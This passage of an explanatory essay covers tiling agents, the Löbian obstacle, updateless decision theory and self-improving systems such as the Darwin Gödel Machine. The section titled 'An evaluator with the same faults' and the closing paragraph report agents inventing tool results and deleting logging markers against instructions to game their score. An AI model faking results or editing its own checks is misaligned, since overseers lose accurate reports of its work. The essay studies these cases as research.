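So soldering is worth no more than charging. Another assumption, limited self-modification, makes the first step possible. Under this assumption, a rewrite can change only one response. It cannot change the response that carries it out, and the new response cannot be another rewrite. Each rewrite therefore corresponds to a single pair of actions.

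"Argmax" in step 4 means the option with the highest value. Until then, the agent has compared particular actions. Step 4 replaces the particular evening action with a description of it, which requires the agent to value the description at least as highly as the action. If the robot knows that it will take the best route but hasn't worked out which one that is, it might value charging and then taking "the best route" at 0.78. It would then rather solder, which is worth 0.8.

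Step 5 deals with the problem of the red and green buttons by requiring the evening action in the best pair to be the one the agent will choose when it considers the evening alone. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, has a stronger requirement that learning how the agent acts in one situation must never change which action is best in another. That would rule out a robot for which the long route is better when its battery is flat.

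Step 6 requires the agent to be certain that it decides by UDT 1.0, though it need not be certain what it will decide. If the robot thought it was equally likely to take either route, charging would be worth only 0.75, and it would solder.

### What takes the place of the Löbian obstacle

Faith in joint argmax plays the same role as the soundness premise in the 2014 derivation. A UDT 1.0 agent knows that its later self will choose the action it rates best, but needs this assumption to conclude that the choice will do as well as the best pair. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the assumption. An agent that already knows all its later choices satisfies it trivially, but doesn't need trust. Demski and colleagues don't construct an agent that satisfies it while still unsure what it will choose.

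They admit that the assumption is strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A player may expect to find a good move, but this agent has to value the move at least as highly as if it had already found it. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

They also admit that the restriction to one changed response is severe. They think a better theorem could relax it, but not remove it entirely for an agent that learns. A rewrite that changes infinitely many responses can go on having new consequences forever, so no finite amount of experience can show whether it was a good idea. Their model also assumes that every rewrite is certain to work.

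The other admitted weakness is the agent's reasoning about itself. Steps 4 to 6 place expectations inside expectations, because the agent estimates the value of acting on its own estimates. Christiano's system of probabilities that refer to themselves might make this rigorous, but nobody could run it on a real computer.

The theorem also doesn't prevent procrastination. Suppose the button has no deadline or discount, and the agent counts the steps, so that each one is a different observation. The agent hasn't worked out how it will break ties, and expects to press with a probability of 0.1 at each later step, independently of the others. It is then certain that it will press eventually, so pressing now, waiting, and waiting but rewriting itself to force a later press all have an expected utility of 1. The assumptions of Theorem 3 can all hold here, so the agent sees no reason to change itself.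 But if it in fact breaks every tie by waiting, it never presses the button.

UDT 1.1 avoids this result because it evaluates whole policies, and the policy of always waiting is worth 0. UDT 1.0 also avoids it if the agent can't tell the steps apart, because waiting now would then mean waiting at every step. Similarly, one choice would settle both presses if the two occasions with the coloured buttons looked the same.

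### An earlier result for logical inductors

A logical inductor could make decisions without UDT's unlimited reasoning. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to work with him on tiling, Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with a limited result of this kind from around 2018.

At every step, Eisenstat's agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and takes the one to which its market assigns the higher expected utility. Utility depends continuously on the whole infinite sequence of actions, meaning that a long enough initial part of the sequence determines it to any desired precision. This excludes the button in the original procrastination paradox, where utility is discontinuous at infinity. When utility is continuous, later actions affect it less and less, so the proof rescales it at each step to keep the differences between actions from vanishing.

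The result compares the agent's own choices with those of another program it could follow for a fixed number of steps, say ten. If the program runs efficiently, the agent eventually expects its own choices to do at least as well, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. This holds for one step because the agent takes the action it rates higher. The proof for two steps uses what the agent will think after the first, and repeating the argument extends the result to ten.

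Each extension assumes that "I take some action" has nearly the same expected utility as the particular action the agent will take. Diffractor's post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* uses a similar assumption, which Diffractor thinks a logical inductor probably meets. Causal decision theory violates this kind of assumption badly. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent that predicts its choices and always wins. The agent expects to win nothing by choosing, but it also thinks that heads and tails would each win half the time, because it imagines changing its choice without changing the prediction. Eisenstat's agent has the same weakness when something predicts it, because its utility depends only on the actions taken. It would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

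There are other obstacles to a more general theorem:

- The proof works out each of the other program's actions in advance. The agent can therefore compare itself only with programs it can simulate, and not with one that uses the agent's own later prices or looks closely at its surroundings. This avoids most of what the Vingean principle makes difficult.
- An agent learns little about actions it never takes. This matters most for rewrites, since it may never have tried anything similar.
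- An agent that forgets may give its earlier self poor advice. If it will have forgotten by next week that another program chose today's actions, its opinion next week will rest on a false picture of today.
- The traders in the market need a list of the agent's past actions. Without one, they may never find the sentences that describe the world the agent is in, among all the sentences of mathematics.

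Trust also doesn't extend to a number of steps that grows with time, where the agent would have to trust itself at every step. Each additional step adds approximate equalities that the market must have learned, and as the number of steps grows, the market may never have learned all the equalities it needs.

### UDT for an agent that can't work everything out

Combining UDT with a logical inductor raises a further difficulty. UDT acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary because it has done so little computation. An agent that kept to the commitments it would have made at the start would ignore everything it worked out later.

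Demski and colleagues use another version of counterfactual mugging to explain when an updateless agent should use what it has learned. Omega's coin is now biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. Suppose that, on tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after these same practice tosses. If p is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying is worth −10p + 100(1 − p), so the agent should pay if p is below 10/11. Suppose instead that Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of which tosses it saw. UDT 1.1 gives both answers, so it takes the evidence into account exactly when Omega does.

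Ideally, the agent would treat the results of its own thinking in the same way. But it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's complete list of beliefs. A sentence stating this list is far longer than any the logical inductor has yet assigned a probability to.

Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each change in the prices becomes an ordinary update on evidence. His conditions still allow an agent to be certain that its prices will never change, and such an agent would assign probability zero to any change. Demski and colleagues therefore consider the construction incomplete. They conjecture that further conditions would make a tiling theorem possible, but they haven't proved one.

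*Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to go further. The manuscript is anonymous and undated (though it cites a paper from September 2025) and mentions no peer review. It first lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε, and shows that the agent then prefers a rewrite by at most ε. This error does not grow in the remaining steps. If the robot undervalues its evening choice by 0.15, charging looks worth 0.75 and soldering 0.8, so it solders for an apparent gain of only 0.05.

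The manuscript then uses a kind of learning agent from a 2023 paper by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. This agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. If the two decisions keep recurring, the agent's average error shrinks to zero, and so does its average preference for rewriting itself. A small average error still allows occasional large ones. An agent that made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would make only seven in its first million rounds, but it could rewrite itself in one of those seven.

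Action coordination depends on a condition that the manuscript calls branch independence, which requires that what the agent does in one situation carry no information about what it does in the other. Suppose action X is worth 0.9 if a good later action follows and 0.2 if a bad one does, while action Y is worth 0.8 or 0.1 respectively. X is better in both cases. But if the agent expects the bad later action after X and the good one after Y, it rates X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8.

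The manuscript offers two alternatives to assuming branch independence. One is to limit the guarantee to situations in which the agent's actual choice is at least as good as the alternatives whatever it does later, but this may exclude the best policy. The other is for the agent to commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It doesn't have to try any real rewrites, because fairness makes each one worth the same as a harmless pair that looks identical. For example, the robot can learn what soldering would achieve by pretending to solder and then taking the short route.

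This method relies on unlimited experience instead of unlimited reasoning. The rewards of each pair must keep a steady average, and the agent must survive every trial. The method doesn't cover a rewrite that an agent considers only once, and an agent with a single decision can't use it, as acknowledged in the manuscript. It still allows only one changed response per rewrite and assumes that the successor uses the same market as its predecessor, so a successor with a new way of reasoning remains an open problem. At least one supporting argument contains a mistake. An appendix gives an example to show that one set of conditions is weaker than another. The example should satisfy the weaker set, but it violates branch independence, which is one of the conditions in that set. The main theorems don't rely on this example, but the mistake is a reason to wait for independent checking.

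### Demski's change of direction

A reader, Towards_Keeperhood, asked Demski how important the Löbian obstacle really was (*All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies*). In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski replied that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thought results based on probabilities could be strong enough, with solutions that looked much less suspicious. He also preferred to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, rather than require a logical proof that each action is safe.

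He doesn't claim to have solved the problem. In the same call for collaborators, he writes that tiling theorems are still far from offering practical advice that isn't obvious, and that he knew of no other earlier tiling researcher who was still working on it. He also rejects reflective oracles as a solution because they sidestep the Vingean principle.

Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, as with Critch's two programs, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's lemma:

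if T ⊢ □(□ϕ → ϕ) → ϕ, then T ⊢ ϕ.

The proof starts from the fact that ϕ implies □ϕ → ϕ. A proof of ϕ therefore gives a proof of □ϕ → ϕ, so T proves □ϕ → □(□ϕ → ϕ). Given the supposition, T then proves □ϕ → ϕ. By necessitation, T also proves □(□ϕ → ϕ), so, by the supposition, it proves ϕ. The proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence or internal necessitation, which is the step where Armstrong found that Löb's proof fails for probabilities.

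Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the special class of rewrites that always work. The agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its later reasoning. In January 2026 he called this an incremental improvement. He planned to work for the rest of the year on how agents form concepts, using Eisenstat's theory of condensation. He hopes it will help to define agency, alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) in terms that still hold when an agent changes how it describes the world.

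## Do the problems reach AI systems that learn and test instead of proving?

Programmers usually find out whether a change has improved a program by running it. Self-improving AI systems now do the same. These are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from explicit axioms. When such a system changes itself, it builds a successor, gives it some tasks and counts how many the successor solves. It doesn't prove that the successor will do well or calculate the successor's expected utility.

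### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proofs, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will do more good than harm. For example, one would expect a new tool for running tests to help a programming assistant, but it may confuse the assistant instead, depending on the task and on how the assistant's language model was trained. Nobody can derive from axioms how a large language model will respond to a new tool, whether or not the model is judging itself, so this difficulty does not come from self-reference.

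The machine starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The language model stays fixed, but the agent's instructions, tools and working methods are ordinary code that the agent can edit.

Each round has four steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
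2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a feature that it lacks.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The machine tests the new agent. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the machine discards it.

The condition in step 4 is much weaker than the target theorem of the 2014 model. A new agent may join the archive even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent, because the parent stays and can have other offspring. In one experiment, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that rejected any agent that scored lower than its parent would have ended that line in round 4.

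Testing is slow, so the machine tests promising agents on more tasks. Each new agent first gets 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more. In the main experiment, an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. Even so, a run of 80 rounds took about two weeks.

### What the scores show

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and a solution may have to change several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its solutions fit in one file. The table compares the first agent with the best one the machine found.

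| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same language model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

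The gains carried over to other language models and, less evenly, to the other benchmark, so the machine had not merely adapted to one set of tasks. But the winning agent's test score can overstate its ability. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. A drop of this kind is to be expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores, because luck probably contributed to the top score.

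Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at modifying itself. They tested this with a version of the machine in which the first agent made all the changes, so no improved agent modified another. Its scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is fairly good evidence that the full machine's agents had become better at improving agents. In another version, without the archive, each new agent started from the latest one that could still edit code, and a single bad change made further progress harder.

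SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used, has since lost much of its standing. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) describe an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

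These faults weaken the result but don't overturn it. The first agent and the best one used the same frozen model, so memorization alone can't explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent. But a better agent may be better at retrieving solutions the model has memorized. The Polyglot scores partly address this concern, because Zhang and colleagues thought models were less likely to have trained on that benchmark.

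### Choosing by descendants or by statistics

An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent offspring. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that takes this into account. It guides its search by "clade-level metaproductivity", a measure of how productive an ancestor and all its descendants (a clade) are together. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of its tasks and its two offspring solve 48 and 49 per cent, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its offspring solve 55 and 60 per cent. B is the better ancestor despite its lower score. The measure comes closer to Schmidhuber's original target theorem, which also had to cover all later rewrites.

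A designer could also require a statistical guarantee for each change. Let a parent and its successor attempt the same n tasks, drawn at random from a large supply. If the successor is really no better, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on luck in random samples, shows that its share of solved tasks will exceed the parent's by

√(2 · ln(1/δ) / n)

or more with a probability of at most δ. With 200 tasks and δ = 0.05, the successor has to win by about 17 percentage points. With 2,400 tasks, a lead of 5 points is enough.

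A machine that runs many such tests will eventually get a wrong result unless it makes the tests stricter. It could allow an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for its k-th test. These probabilities add up to no more than 0.05, however many tests there are. For the billionth test, δ is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but about 36,000 tasks are still enough to confirm a lead of 5 points, because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The machine would need new tasks for each test, and the guarantee covers only tasks of the kind it samples.

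### Why Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a test

Löb's theorem concerns theories that prove "if ϕ has a proof, then ϕ". The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such theory. Its evidence for a new agent is a record from running that agent, such as "solved 100 of 200 tasks", so it doesn't need to assume that the agent reasons correctly. The new agent may use the same language model as its parent and reason in the same way. This is the difficult case for an agent that relies on proofs, but it doesn't make solved tasks harder to count.

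Testing also satisfies the Vingean principle. A parent can see that a solution passes its tests even if it could never have found the solution itself, just as a weak chess player can see that Deep Blue has won.

The disadvantage of a test is that, unlike a proof, it covers only the cases it includes. The agent in the 2014 model needed a guarantee that its successor would do at least as well as the default whatever it observed. A score on 200 programming tasks supports only a prediction about similar tasks in similar conditions. That prediction may be wrong, but not because of Löb's theorem. The theorem would become relevant again if a learned system accepted changes only on formal proof, because it applies to the proofs regardless of what kind of system produces them.

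### An evaluator with the same faults

A system that tests its successors has to trust the test instead of their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where this trust was misplaced. The language model in their agents sometimes wrote out the result of using a tool without having used it. For example, it would write that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 150 rounds to fix this fault. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted the tool use as faked.

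One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its lineage had tried several remedies, including one that removed invented results from the model's output. Another agent scored the full 2 points after only two changes in its lineage. It deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without markers, the scoring program detected no imitation, but the model still invented results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they found that such tricks were more frequent when they didn't hide it.

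This shows that a self-improving system can give a perfect score to a change that fixes nothing. The verifier of the 2014 self-trusting agent also approved bad actions, but that failure follows from Löb's theorem and affects every agent of that design. The scoring program's failure came from a gap that its designers could close once they noticed it.

A gap is harder to notice if the evaluator is an AI system with the same blind spots as the system it evaluates. Suppose an agent misses one in ten of the errors in its own code. If a judge also misses one in ten, independently of the agent, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But a judge based on the same model may miss exactly the same errors as the agent, in which case one in ten still gets through. AI judges are already in use. One improvement the Darwin Gödel Machine found was to make several attempts at a task and have a language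 model choose the best.

The claim that faults shared by a system and its evaluator could spoil a long series of self-improvements so far rests on argument rather than evidence. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a version of Hugo de Garis's argument that changes to the structures at the top of a self-improving system are hard to assess because no higher module judges those structures. This problem is only analogous to the Löbian obstacle, and it leads to the opposite error. The Löbian obstacle makes an agent reject a successor that it has good reason to accept, whereas shared faults make an evaluator approve one despite good reason to reject it.

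### Effects that no test observes

Some faults don't show up in any test. Yampolskiy warns that errors are very hard to detect if they don't lower a system's performance. They may accumulate from one generation to the next, like mutations, until the system breaks down or misjudges its own later versions. Suppose a change makes an agent corrupt its files after a thousand hours of continuous running. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts a strict time limit on every run, so the agent would pass all its tests and its descendants would inherit the fault. The archive would still contain an ancestor without the fault, but nobody would have a reason to go back to it.

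This too is an argument, and no one has demonstrated it in these systems. It follows from the limits of any finite test, as does Demski and colleagues' remark that an agent can't fully learn the effects of a permanent change from finite experience. It resembles the procrastination paradox in one respect, since no finite record refutes the agent's false belief there either. But the procrastinating agent has an argument for its belief, while a system with a slow fault has just never seen the fault.

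### Leaving the work to a later version

A closer counterpart to the procrastination paradox would be a line of agents in which each one is valued only for what its successors will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine may seem to invite this, because it favours agents with productive descendants over agents that do well themselves. If an agent's value were simply the predicted value of its successor, we would have

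V(agent n) = V(agent n + 1),

which any constant satisfies, like the equation EU(wait) = EU(wait) for the button. Each agent could then look promising forever although none of them ever solved a task.

Counting tasks that descendants have already solved prevents endless postponement, because a lineage that has solved nothing gets no credit. A fixed number of rounds also acts as a deadline. A system could still postpone forever if it replaced these counts with a forecast and never compared the forecast with results. The procrastination paradox is therefore only an analogy for learned systems. They could still spend all their time improving themselves and do no useful work, but this can happen without the paradox. Hutter's immortal agent makes the same mistake without trusting anyone's proofs, because it works forever to earn a longer holiday.

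### Are the two problems limits on self-improvement?

Yampolskiy lists both problems among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, in which a system also improves its ability to improve itself. He argues that a system can verify that its modified versions still have its original goal only if it knows that whatever it proves is true, and that Löb's theorem rules out such knowledge.

This is the Löbian obstacle, but Yampolskiy makes it sound more general than it is. It stops a system that has to prove, in its own theory, that its successor's reasoning is sound. Yampolskiy also describes another kind of self-improvement, in which a system engineers and tests its own replacement. He cites Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who insisted that systems that program themselves have to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness aren't tractable. The Darwin Gödel Machine does roughly this,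 and Löb's theorem didn't stop it from modifying itself over 80 rounds.

His account of the procrastination paradox also differs from the original. He writes that a system will find a change just as desirable, and just as likely to happen, if it makes the change later. Postponing it therefore seems harmless, and the system may put it off forever. The premise is false for most improvements. If a change would let a system solve 50 tasks a day instead of 20, each day of delay means 30 fewer tasks solved, so the system has a reason to make the change today. When delay loses nothing, acting now and acting later are equally good, and the system may choose later every time. It can do this without relying on its successor's arguments, as Fred does when he says "0" on every occasion and wins nothing.

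Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it rewrote itself and then solved the problem, the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so it could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. But there is a contradiction only if we equate what the program can do now with what it could do after rewriting itself. Yampolskiy also argues informally that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent. However, Deep Blue's programmers produced a program that played chess much better than they did.

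His other obstacles are more relevant to systems that test. A change that makes a program better at chess may make it worse at poker, so the system has to decide what counts as an improvement. It would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem. David Chalmers suggested that the properties we want to increase may not increase with the ability to design better systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that they do, and the comparison in which the first agent made all the changes supports that assumption for programming. These are ordinary difficulties of measurement and prediction, and a system could face them without reasoning about its own proofs.

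The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI systems would decline to improve themselves, because a more capable successor could be as dangerous to them as advanced AI could be to people. This danger is also a matter of ordinary uncertainty. An agent could be certain that its successor reasons correctly and still fear its goals, since a sound theory is as useful for bad goals as for good ones. The agent might overcome this fear by studying how the successor behaves or forms its goals, whereas no observation of a successor can supply the axiom missing from ZFC.

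### How much confidence does a change need?

Even if today's systems improve themselves without proofs, more capable ones might need them. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but considered it a natural one for reasoning about source code. They thought a self-improving system would probably use some form of it whenever it needed very high confidence that a later version's code had a formal property.

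*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that proofs are attractive for self-modification because, if the axioms are true, each proof adds no significant independent risk. Independent risks add up quickly. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a system, the system has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, and practically none of surviving a billion. To keep the total risk over a billion changes below 1 per cent, each change may carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion. Suppose instead that a proof supports each change and that we are 99 per cent sure of the axioms. If the axioms are true, the conclusions of all billion proofs are true as well, so the total risk stays at 1 per cent, apart from mistakes in checking the proofs.

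Researchers argued about this in 2013 in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who worked on machine learning and program verification, pointed out that people predict their own and others' behaviour fairly reliably without proving anything, and asked why AI should be fundamentally different.

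Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a complete computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent while keeping its values. It considers billions of changes, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would end up broken or with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change requires and gave up on making a billion of them. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for a person to become confident enough about most of the changes. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but thought it wasn't reliable enough for this task.

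Steinhardt thought that a system could avoid the difficulty by choosing successors that are easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record every possible transition between groups, erring on the side of including too many. A program can always answer questions about the resulting finite model. Methods like this have been very successful with complex software. As a more general strategy, he suggested requiring a proof that each change is safe.

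Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started from this requirement. A first AI system might analyse the second in detail, but it can't analyse the millionth, which a much more intelligent predecessor will build using principles the first doesn't understand. It has to argue that the millionth system is safe because each system in the chain builds only safe successors. Steinhardt's methods examine what a particular program does, but Fallenstein wanted an argument about programs that nobody has written yet, and that kind of argument runs into the Löbian obstacle.

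Steinhardt remained unconvinced, objecting that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and that all the concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification counted against it. Fallenstein conceded that nobody could write down a self-rewriting general AI that meets the obstacle in the real world, since nobody could write down any general AI. They traced their disagreement to whether there is a kind of reasoning that is more like human thought than like formal logic, escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt accepted, with some reservations, that he expected there to be one, while Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely.

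The statistical tests described above answer only part of Fallenstein's challenge. They can keep the total risk small over a billion proposals, but only if the system accepts few of them. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, at most 20 changes can each add 5 points. If a system accepts a billion improvements, their average gain must be less than a billionth of the scale. Even in the best case for testing, such a change alters the result of only about one task in a billion, so the system would need around a billion tasks to see any difference. For many small changes, a proof is more practical. For example, one can prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one, without having to trust a successor's reasoning.

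The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests another answer, which is to make changes reversible. Some of its agents lose the ability to edit code, but this does little harm because their ancestors are still in the archive. A system that can undo its mistakes needs much less confidence in each change than the emulation, which has no other copy to fall back on. The archive doesn't help against a change that spoils the evaluator or does damage outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents run. Fallenstein's arithmetic still holds for such changes. Eighty rounds of supervised changes to a programming tool also tell us very little about a billion changes to a system that acts in the world.

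### Christiano's objection

Another comment under Muehlhauser's post appears to be by Paul Christiano, since its writer calls the 2013 system of probabilities that refer to themselves "my result". The writer partly defends MIRI, arguing that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that people's ability to reason this way doesn't make the gap uninteresting. But the writer didn't want a system to prove things about its algorithms. Justified beliefs about them would be enough, and the system could form these by any available means, including generalising from experience.

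In a later essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano expects a capable reasoner to treat trust in itself as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. On this view, deciding whether to install a successor is like deciding whether to build a bridge or hire an employee. A system that makes such decisions well will also make this one well, so researchers don't have to solve the problem of self-trust for it in advance.

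The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this view, since it judges a new version of itself by the same kind of evidence it would use for any other program. But an agent with good general judgement may still decide badly under uncertainty because of what it believes about its later decisions. Wyeth's swimmer relies too little on its later self, while the agents that use Christiano's own system of probabilities rely too much on later agents to press the button. These examples are idealised, though, and an agent that could observe the results of similar decisions might well learn to avoid both mistakes.

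### Keeping one level fixed

Towards_Keeperhood, the reader who asked Demski how important the Löbian obstacle was, also suggested that researchers could assume one level of the learning algorithm never changes, while everything the algorithm produces may become very powerful. In today's deep learning, for example, the rule that adjusts a network's connections stays the same while the network learns. Towards_Keeperhood thought this assumption might make it easier to show that the system will end up with desirable properties.

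Demski was more pessimistic, arguing that if we don't know how a learning algorithm achieves its results, we can't rule out that it produces agents inside itself with their own views about self-improvement. We also can't rely on what the learning process would eventually converge to, because interesting systems take too long to converge.

Fixing a level helps with the Löbian obstacle when the designers have already approved that level, so the system never has to. Fixing it isn't enough by itself, because the obstacle arises in the 2014 model when the agent keeps its theory and its verifier forever. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the designers chose the language model, the archive and the way the machine selects parents, and the agents can't change them or be asked to approve them. Zhang and colleagues left the search process fixed mainly because they lacked the computing power to let it evolve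 as well. They suggest making it editable in future, but they also mention the option of an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, with gains in several domains. If such systems perform better, developers will have a reason to give up the fixed level.

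Even an evaluator that never changes can fail if the system controls the evaluator's input. In the experiment on invented tool use, the agent with the perfect score changed its own log, which was the scoring program's only input. The agent didn't touch the scoring program itself, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden from it.
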